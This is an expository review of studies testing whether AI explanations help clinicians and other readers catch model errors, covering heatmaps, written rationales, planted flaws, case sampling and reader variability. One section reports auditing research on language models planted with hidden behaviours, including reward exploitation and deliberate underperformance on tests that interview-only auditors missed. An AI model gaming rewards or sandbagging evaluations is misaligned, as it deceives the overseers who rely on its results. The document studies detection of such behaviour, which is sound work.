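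For language models, investigators can edit the prompt and run the model again. In one example from *Would this change your answer?*, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They turned experiments like this into test questions with known answers. A claim that an edit changes a behaviour counted as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. These experiments establish what affects the model's behaviour, but not which internal steps produce it. The researchers treated only the measured effects of the edits as truth, not their own written explanations of the behaviour.

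Baer and colleagues avoided the uncertainty by simulating both the data and the AI. They showed 200 people graphs with a highlighted region that overlapped the part determining the AI's decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more graphs. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. A small gain on an automated measure of faithfulness may therefore make no difference to readers.

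### Why a radiologist's outline cannot test faithfulness

A common way to score a heatmap is to measure its overlap with a radiologist's outline of the disease. But a radiologist could draw that outline before anyone had trained the model, so it contains no information about what the model does.

One pneumothorax model might rely on the collapsed lung and another on the chest drain, but the radiologist's outline is the same for both. A faithful heatmap of the drain model falls outside the outline and scores badly, while an unfaithful one that highlights the lung scores well. High overlap therefore shows that a heatmap is plausible, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the investigators have separately shown that the model relies on the outlined region.

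Asking radiologists to interpret the heatmap does not solve the problem. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) made heatmaps for 20 lung scans by masking small blocks of each scan and recording how the AI's cancer score changed, which ties the maps to the model's behaviour. Thirty-six radiologists then described the highlighted regions in their own words. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of 41 areas. In the three benign cases that the AI had called malignant, most of them also saw a nodule, and they used several terms associated with cancer more often than in the benign cases it had classified correctly. Seeing which regions affected the AI's score would not reliably have shown them that it was wrong.

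### Clinically correct explanations

An explanation can also be right or wrong about the patient. A rationale that mentions fluid at the base of the left lung is factually wrong if there is none, whether or not the model relied on that area. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied how this kind of correctness affects clinicians.

Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a heatmap, with a written rationale, or with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right for 70% of the images. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and told participants that each condition used a different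 AI, although all four used the same image classifier.

Three radiologists supplied the reference standard. They decided by majority whether each finding was present and rated the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Radiologists who thought the advice was right rated how correctly the explanation supported it, while those who did not rated how correctly it pointed to findings that would be relevant to the advice. Kayser and colleagues averaged the ratings and split the explanations at the median, which gave four combinations of correct or incorrect advice with a higher-rated or lower-rated explanation.

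| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Revealing and convincing explanations should help, because their quality matches that of the advice, while misleading and confusing ones should do harm. Average accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but several differences do not show up in this average.

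| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Text vs heatmap | −6.2 |
| Advice wrong | Text vs both | −7.3 |
| Confusing | Text vs heatmap | +6.6 |
| Confusing | Text vs both | +5.7 |
| Revealing or convincing | Both vs no explanation | +6.3 |
| Revealing or convincing | Both vs text | +7.1 |
| Revealing or convincing | Both vs heatmap | +4.5 |
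| Misleading or confusing | Heatmap vs no explanation | −4.9 |
| Misleading or confusing | Both vs no explanation | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |

Written rationales made participants more willing to accept the AI's advice, with agreement at 67.3% compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the rationales were misleading, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree than with no explanation. The extra agreement hurt them when the advice was wrong and helped them when it was right but poorly explained, as with the reassuring explanations in the earlier example. Participants nevertheless ranked the AI with rationales first on average and the one with heatmaps last.

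Some of the differences lost statistical significance after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heatmaps in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant. However, a hospital could not show only those explanations, because it would first have to know whether the advice was right.

The reference standard also has weaknesses. The radiologists knew what the AI had suggested when they judged each X-ray, which may have biased them towards its answer. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.50, even though Kayser and colleagues had excluded cases that one radiologist called "not present" and another "definitely present". Excluding those cases makes the remaining answers more reliable, but removes the X-rays on which clinicians might most want advice.

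Kayser and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from correctness, and their study did not measure faithfulness. An explanation that faithfully described the model's bad reasons for wrong advice would probably receive a low correctness rating and count as revealing. A misleading explanation might describe the X-ray accurately but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Planting a known flaw

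If investigators cannot discover why an existing model gives its answers, they can train one to rely on a cue they have chosen. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty, so that the models could learn to recognise the class from that cue.

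The researchers tested whether each model had learned the cue. They chose images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the class associated with it, then added the cue and counted how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. The normal models let them measure false alarms.

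Adebayo and colleagues then compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For the flawed bone-age models, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the cue was the tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 when it was the blur. Heatmaps from normal models also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged images, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the model relied on it.

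The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned about possible false cues. The explanations were heatmaps, concept scores from testing with concept activation vectors, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

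| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: flawed model | Warning: normal model | Warning: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants with both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, the median rating fell from 4 to 3 with heatmaps and concept scores, so these participants may have noticed something, but a 3 is not a rejection. Participants shown influential images gave both models the same rating, which suggests general caution rather than detection. However, medians on a five-point scale are crude, and participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the normal one.

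The results without a warning are closer to a real audit, where nobody knows which flaw to expect. Concept scores are at a particular disadvantage in that setting because users have to choose a concept before they can test it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion, arguing from a computational measure that some explanations may expose unknown cues. That would show that the explanations contain the information, but not that people can find it.

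### People searching for hidden behaviour

The biased models that Jabbour and colleagues showed to hospital clinicians also had planted flaws. Recent studies have planted subtler behaviours in language models and much more obvious ones in simple classifiers.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) wrote a rule predicting that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because they wrote the rule, they knew what it used. They showed 83 people eight candidates with the rule's predictions and asked whether each candidate would pass. Some participants also saw accuracy statistics, and others saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. This added information was accurate but didn't reveal the rule.

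People who saw everything agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3% of the wrong predictions, compared with 75.3%. Nobody fully identified the rule, and in the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people reported problems with race or gender. An explanation can therefore mislead even if it contains no false statements. However, all participants saw the same discriminatory rule, so the study doesn't measure false alarms.

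Researchers test interpretability tools on language models in "auditing games", in which teams search for a behaviour that someone else has planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In another, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests. The successful teams in the first game had tools including sparse autoencoder features, but four teams examining one model is equivalent to a reader study with four readers and one case. The game is also hard to repeat, since people who know the answer cannot play again.

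Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases, such as a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator identified in 8 of 16 attempts with the features and 1 of 16 without. Tools often turned up relevant evidence that the investigator then misinterpreted or ignored. Human readers may have the same difficulty, but these results don't measure how often.

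### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The main objection to planted flaws is that they may be unnaturally easy to find. Models usually acquire flaws from large and varied training data. An investigator typically adds one through brief training devoted to it, which can leave obvious traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, provide the most direct evidence. They trained small language models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour in seven ways and tried to match how often the models showed it. One of their tools, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, was right in 41.1% of tests on models trained directly, but in only 16.3% when a new model had learned the behaviour by imitating one of them.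 It was right in 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the behaviour into a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise. A tool's score could therefore depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw.

*Would this change your answer?* supports the same conclusion. Three tools that had helped AI investigators find planted behaviour did not help them predict how edits would affect natural behaviour. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up in a model's internal activity as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The causes of natural behaviour usually lie in the prompt, and the tools rarely connected them to the response. The tasks also differed, so planting may not fully explain the contrast.

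Success on a planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that readers would find a natural one. Failure is stronger evidence that they would miss a natural one, provided the planted flaw is at least as conspicuous. Readers who overlook a bright hospital tag, for example, are unlikely to notice a faint difference between scanners. But some planted flaws, such as a blurred background or a behaviour learned by imitation, may be harder to find than many natural ones, so this argument does not apply to all of them.

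Planted flaws remain useful because investigators know the right answer for every model and can therefore calculate sensitivity and specificity. A study can depend less on one kind of flaw by planting several in different ways and by including natural flaws that experiments have confirmed. For the pneumothorax model, investigators could digitally remove the chest drain from X-rays and see whether the model's answers changed, while checking that similar edits elsewhere had no such effect.

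The planted behaviour also needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 models from AuditBench against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed. The other six may have had a weaker version of the behaviour, but a reader who failed to find it would not necessarily have missed anything substantial.

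Planting a flaw in a model can also damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to answer "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason because training had taught it to produce only a single word. Researchers studying written rationales would have mistaken this side effect of training for a failure of the explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model keeps its general abilities and ordinary style of response, and that it shows the planted behaviour only when the trigger is present. They tested medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, by comparing answers to the same case descriptions with and without the patient characteristic that triggers the bias.

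## Choosing cases and setting how often the model is wrong

Once investigators can tell a model's right outputs from its wrong ones, they must decide how many of each to show readers. If the model is good, keeping its natural error rate is rarely practical. For example, if a pneumothorax model is wrong on 2% of X-rays, a reader would have to judge about 2,500 X-rays to see 50 mistakes. Most investigators therefore raise the error rate, and many also choose the individual cases, so the accuracy they report depends partly on these choices.

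### Four ways to draw cases

Consecutive sampling takes every eligible case that arrives in a set period, such as all the chest X-rays from one emergency department in March. Random sampling draws cases by chance from a larger pool. Both roughly preserve the natural mix of patients and model errors, but a small sample may contain hardly any errors. For the model that is wrong on 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 X-rays would include two errors on average, and about one sample in eight would include none.

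Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups and draws at random within each. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) sampled mammograms from 30 women with breast cancer and 170 without, deliberately oversampling the cancers. An explanation study can likewise divide outputs into wrong and right and oversample the wrong ones.

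The mammograms that Molins and colleagues used were both stratified and enriched, since enrichment describes what a set contains regardless of how the investigators chose its cases. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors read chest X-rays before and after seeing AI heatmaps. Each doctor's set had a higher share of pneumothoraces than the study's whole collection.

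Enrichment does little harm if investigators can correct for it by weighting the cases in the analysis. If they draw 50 wrong outputs at random from the 400 a model produced, the sample represents all 400 and they can weight it accordingly. Weighting can't correct for picking cases by hand because they look instructive, since those cases don't represent any known group. The temptation to hand-pick is strong in explanation research, where a clear heatmap makes a better demonstration than a muddled one. Investigators should therefore draw the cases before anyone has looked at the explanations.

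### Easy and hard cases

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number, because some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. Suppose readers without explanations catch 90% of a model's obvious mistakes and 40% of its subtle ones, and explanations raise the second figure to 60% but don't change the first. The measured benefit then depends on what share of the mistakes in the study are subtle.

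| Share of mistakes that are obvious | Sensitivity without explanations | Sensitivity with explanations | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 66% | 16 |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 10 |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 4 |

If the model's real mistakes are mostly subtle, a study full of obvious ones will make readers look better at catching mistakes than they are and make the explanations look nearly useless. Investigators can avoid this by also grouping the wrong outputs by difficulty and reporting a result for each group. They need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the readers' answers, such as ratings from radiologists who take no further part in the study.

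### Many physicians, eight X-rays

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, ran one of the largest experiments on explanations with physicians. Their 220 participants, most still in training, were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each viewed eight chest X-rays online with a short patient history, and after each one saw advice presented as coming from "ChestAId", an AI that performed about as well as experts. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice. Every physician was due to receive correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two, in a random arrangement, and could accept, edit or discard it before giving a final diagnosis.

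Each physician was also randomly assigned one kind of explanation for the whole study. Local explanations were boxes drawn around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. Global explanations showed a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

| Advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations | Difference (points) |
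|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 |

Local explanations had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was correct (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). Prinster and colleagues found no significant difference when the advice was incorrect (p = 0.39), but they warn that they may have had too few answers to detect one (429, compared with 1,306 for correct advice).

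Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with local explanations. Prinster and colleagues combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Simple trust was higher with local explanations whether the advice was right or wrong, so these explanations may have helped mainly by making physicians quicker to agree. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation.

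ChestAId's advice also included a confidence level, from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with local explanations only if the confidence level was low, and the other physicians did better with them only if it was high. This pattern is hard to interpret because the investigators drew more precise boxes and chose more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so the explanations changed along with the confidence level. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment compares two kinds of explanation but can't show that either is better than none.

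The 220 physicians gave 1,735 answers, but those answers covered only eight X-rays. Each X-ray has its own peculiarities, such as a fracture hidden behind another rib or a wrong suggestion that sounds convincing. These affect every physician who sees it, so recruiting more physicians does not average them out. Prinster and colleagues published the results for each X-ray, so anyone can leave one X-ray out and recalculate how accurate the physicians were when the advice was incorrect.

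| X-rays included | Local | Global | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 |
| All except the normal X-ray | 23.9% | 24.3% | −0.4 |
| All except the rib fracture | 23.8% | 29.0% | −5.2 |

Removing one image nearly eliminates the difference, and removing another doubles it. Global explanations did better on four of the eight images and local explanations on the other four. The result for correct advice is much steadier, since local explanations did better on seven of the eight, though on one of those seven by less than a percentage point.

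Psychologists call this the stimulus-as-fixed-factor problem. Herbert Clark raised it in 1973 about language researchers, who tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the same criticism of social psychology in 2012. An analysis that accounts only for variation among people treats the items as fixed, so a second laboratory that reuses them may reliably reproduce the result even if it comes from a quirk of those items.

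The results of a study with many readers and few items therefore apply only to those items. The same limit applies to a study of ten hand-picked features inside a network. Crowdsourcing makes it easy to add readers instead of cases, because another hundred participants cost much less than another hundred cases with verified answers. But extra readers cannot reduce the part of the result's variance that comes from the cases, so only more cases will help.

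### Reweighting the results

Prinster and colleagues chose to make a quarter of the advice wrong, to resemble an AI that is right more often than not. Another hospital's AI may be wrong more or less often. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, then:

overall accuracy = *p* × accuracy with right advice + (1 − *p*) × accuracy with wrong advice

With the physicians' results and *p* = 0.75, local explanations give 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6, or about 75.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

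| Share of advice that is right | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 32.0% |

Based on the point estimates, the ranking reverses only when the advice is right less than a quarter of the time, and nobody would deploy an AI that bad. But the difference between global and local explanations when the advice is wrong is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 11 points in favour of global explanations to 6 points in favour of local ones, and it is probably too narrow because it treats all the answers as independent. If the true difference were 11 points in favour of global explanations, they would come out ahead whenever the advice was right less than about 59% of the time.

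In other experiments, the ranking could reverse within the range of ordinary AI performance. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of how people judged meals, inductive explanations led deductive ones by 15 points when the AI was wrong and trailed them by 3 points when it was right. The two kinds would tie overall if the AI were right five times in six. At the 75% accuracy the researchers used, inductive explanations led by 1.5 points. At 90%, deductive explanations would have led by 1.2 points, although the 3-point difference behind that reversal could be due to chance.

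Investigators should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, each with its uncertainty, and then combine the two using the error rate expected where people will use the model. Anyone whose model has a different error rate can recalculate the combined figure. That figure should never appear alone, because it can hide poor performance when the AI is wrong. With local explanations and an AI that is right 95% of the time, physicians would diagnose 89% of cases correctly, but they would still give the wrong diagnosis in about three-quarters of the cases where the AI was wrong.

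Reweighting assumes that the two separate accuracies stay the same when the error rate changes, but they might not, for two reasons. The first is that a real model probably makes more of its mistakes on difficult X-rays, where physicians are also less able to correct it. Prinster and colleagues assigned the wrong advice at random, so the same X-ray came with correct advice for some physicians and incorrect advice for others. This isolates the effect of the advice well, but it means the wrong advice wasn't concentrated on difficult X-rays. A study that uses a real model's outputs avoids this problem, provided that its wrong outputs are a random sample of the model's mistakes.

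The other reason is that people may search differently when mistakes are rare.

### Do readers miss more when targets are rare?

Radiologists have studied this question by varying prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease. In a laboratory experiment published in 2003, David Gur and colleagues had 14 readers interpret chest images at prevalences of abnormalities from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on the AUC. This suggests that enrichment does not change how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases. However, the AUC does not depend on a reader's threshold, and a later reanalysis of the same data found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence.

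Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the prevalence of cancer affects radiologists' decisions in a working clinic. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and slipped them into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read the inserted cases without recognising them, and only one radiologist read each case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, at 50% prevalence.

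| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, so those seven were visible to people who expected to see cancer. Evans and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to a shift in threshold, which would be consistent with the unchanged AUC in the 2003 experiment. The laboratory readers gained more in sensitivity than they lost in specificity, so they may also have discriminated somewhat better, but one pair of error rates from each setting isn't enough to tell.

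The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the radiologists believed a real patient was waiting for the result, while in the laboratory they knew they were in a study and read 100 cases in about three hours. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced the misses there. They also explain why nobody can run the ideal experiment. Raising prevalence to 50% in a real clinic would immediately reveal the experiment, and lowering it to 1% in a laboratory would require radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

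Expectation alone may be enough to move the threshold. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) had 33 radiologists in three groups look for cancer on the same 47 chest X-rays, and used the clinical histories to vary how much disease they expected. It found that higher expectations led to more false alarms. *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests* (Willis, 2012) reports a possible effect of prevalence on junior doctors' readings of X-rays, where the threshold is implicit.

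For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur's group had nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The set was enriched, as in most reader studies. In the clinic, the radiologists performed significantly better on average than in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another (p < 0.01).

Evans and colleagues found fewer missed cancers in the laboratory, while Gur's group found better performance in the clinic. These results do not directly contradict each other. Evans and colleagues' main finding concerns sensitivity, whereas Gur's group judged sensitivity and specificity together, and a reader who catches more cancers but raises many more false alarms can be worse overall. The cases also differed, since Evans and colleagues deliberately included some cancers that radiologists had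 missed at an earlier screening. But nobody has shown that these differences fully explain the disagreement, and it would be unwise to assume that readers always perform better, or always worse, in a laboratory.

None of these experiments varied how often an AI was wrong, so applying them to explanations assumes that rare model errors are like rare cancers. This is plausible, because people who see a wrong output in every fourth case will soon expect more, while people who see one in fifty may stop looking for errors and stop reading the explanations. An enriched study is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate readers' sensitivity to a model's errors. Its estimate of the difference between two explanations may be more accurate, since readers face the same error rate with both, but that difference could also shrink when errors are rarer if one of the explanations works only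 for people who are already suspicious.

An explanation study can test this more easily than a screening clinic can, because many of its cases take seconds to judge. Investigators could give one group of readers a set in which 25% of the outputs are wrong and another group a longer set in which 5% are wrong, with some of the same wrong outputs in both. If the two groups catch the shared errors equally often, reweighting is safer. All readers should receive the same information about the model's accuracy, because telling people that an AI performs like an expert, as Prinster and colleagues did, sets an expectation regardless of the actual error rate.

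### An emergency department

Deploying a model in routine work avoids the artificial error rate. Ud Din and colleagues classify only 4 of their 51 studies as prospective clinical deployments. They single out the emergency-department study mentioned earlier as a critical real-world counterpoint to the experiments. In that study, Grad-CAM heatmaps reportedly did not change physicians' diagnoses.

The original study does not show this. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) surveyed physicians at two hospitals in Southern California during the first wave of the pandemic. The model coloured each part of a chest X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia there. This coloured map was the model's output, not a Grad-CAM explanation of a separate prediction.

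The survey had three short questions. The model had analysed 1,855 X-rays, and the 45 physicians gave 202 responses, each about one of them. In 41 responses (20%), the physician said that the map had contributed to a medical decision. Physicians could name more than one kind of decision, and 12 responses mentioned the treatment plan, 11 diagnostic testing and 6 the final diagnosis. Some physicians said that the map had drawn their attention to subtle signs they had missed, or had led them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive.

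Six responses out of 202 is a small number, and it reflects what physicians reported rather than what they did. Carlile and colleagues did not record a diagnosis before the physician saw the map or check whether the final diagnosis was right. A physician who reported no contribution may have ignored the map, rejected it or found that it agreed with a decision already made. The respondents were whoever was available and willing, and Carlile and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

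The 3% of responses that mention the final diagnosis cannot be compared with the results of Prinster and colleagues' experiment, where physicians usually went wrong when the advice was wrong, so the contrast does not show that experiments exaggerate the influence of AI. Physicians may also be unaware of an influence, as Prinster and colleagues' participants seem to have been when the kind of explanation affected their accuracy but not their ratings. Carlile and colleagues did not establish how often the model was wrong on these patients, so nobody can separate responses to good advice from responses to bad advice.

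Investigators could get that missing information from a deployment by using Evans and colleagues' method. They would insert X-rays with known diagnoses and known model outputs, including some wrong outputs, into the ordinary workload and record what physicians decided. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient records, keep the inserted cases out of any official report and tell any radiologist who tried to file an abnormal finding that the case had been inserted. They also chose mammograms that radiologists read in batches, hours or days after the scan. In an emergency department, a fictitious patient would take a physician's attention away from real patients, so this method suits work that can wait.

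## Choosing readers and measuring how much they differ

Qualified specialists can make opposite recommendations from the same image. Elmore and colleagues (1994), in *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms*, gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms, 27 from women with breast cancer and 123 from women who showed no sign of it over three years. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and 11% to 65% of the women without it.

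For a quarter of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up. But ten readers form 45 pairs, and this disagreement occurred in only 3% of all pairwise comparisons. The first figure tends to grow as readers are added, so the second is better for comparing studies with different numbers of readers.

*Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (1994), by Howard, one of the investigators, reports that the most sensitive radiologist called 23 of the 27 cancers suspicious and none normal, while the least sensitive called 10 suspicious and 6 normal. When the radiologists read the same mammograms again five months later, they agreed with their own earlier readings more than with one another's, so the differences were not just momentary lapses. Eight of the ten later met to discuss the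 disputed cases. They had seen different things in the images, described them differently, and needed different amounts of suspicion before acting.

### Skill, threshold and response to explanations

Two readers can differ in skill or, like the two radiologists Metz imagines, only in their threshold for acting. In *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996) measured both kinds of difference among 108 radiologists who read the same 79 mammograms. Sensitivity varied by at least 40 percentage points, and the rate at which radiologists recommended biopsies for women without cancer varied by at least 45. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, varied by at most 11%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in threshold.

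Readers also differ in skill. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 mammograms from women with symptoms. Sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%. It varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, which differences in threshold alone would not produce. But the radiologists read mammograms from different patients, so chance and the mix of cases probably widened the range.

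Readers also differ in how much their performance changes when they see explanations, and a study of explanations has to deal with this. In the invented example below, two groups of four readers judge the same cases with and without explanations. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Reader | Group 1, without | Group 1, with | Group 2, without | Group 2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | 74 | 89 |
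| B | 70 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| D | 90 | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| Average | 75 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

The readers in group 1 differ greatly in skill, but all gain 5 points. Subtracting each reader's first score from the second removes the differences in skill, so the gain is clear. The readers in group 2 have almost the same skill but respond very differently to the explanations. Their average gain is also 5 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −10 to +20, even ignoring the variation among cases. Four new readers could easily do worse with the explanations. This uneven response, rather than differences in skill, makes it hard to compare conditions, and the statistical analysis has to include it as a separate source of variance.

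Differences in skill cancel out only if the same readers work under both conditions. If different people see each kind of explanation, one group may score higher because it happens to contain better readers. Investigators can reduce this problem by recruiting large groups or by also measuring everyone's unaided performance.

### Lay people, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares how people with different levels of medical knowledge respond to the same kinds of explanation. The preprint covers 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

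The lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images from a pool of 82, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The physicians and students had a harder task. They saw 12 images from a larger pool that covered 34 skin conditions, and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. The AI was right on about 79% of these images.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support:

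- the AI's prediction and its confidence
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images
- the prediction with a written explanation from a language model, GPT-4V

They also varied the order. In half of the conditions, which were human-first, participants answered unaided and then again with the AI. In the AI-first conditions, participants answered with the AI's help and then reconsidered with it hidden.

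AI support raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of support.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four kinds of support rank in the same order in every column, and those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We would expect this if the support made people follow the AI more often without helping them spot its mistakes. The losses are larger than the gains partly because lay people were right about 70% of the time unaided, so they had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations did significantly more harm than the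 prediction alone (p = 0.035), although the overall differences between the four kinds were not significant.

The way Xu and colleagues produced the written explanations limits what the result means. A separate classifier made each diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V that diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to give only the reasons for it. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its explanations were justifications written after the fact. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have made the explanations sound confident. Explanations that expressed doubt or described the classifier faithfully might have affected people differently.

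The physicians' results are harder to interpret. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by about 21 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with written explanations. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. The preprint's averages show the same order, but the physicians may have done equally well with both, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanations (p = 0.268).

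Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The small change may not mean that the physicians resisted the advice, because accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't lower accuracy when the physician would have missed the diagnosis anyway. If the physicians were right on about 11.5% of these images unaided, wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by only about 12 points even if they had all followed it every time. To find out whether they resisted it, investigators would need to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

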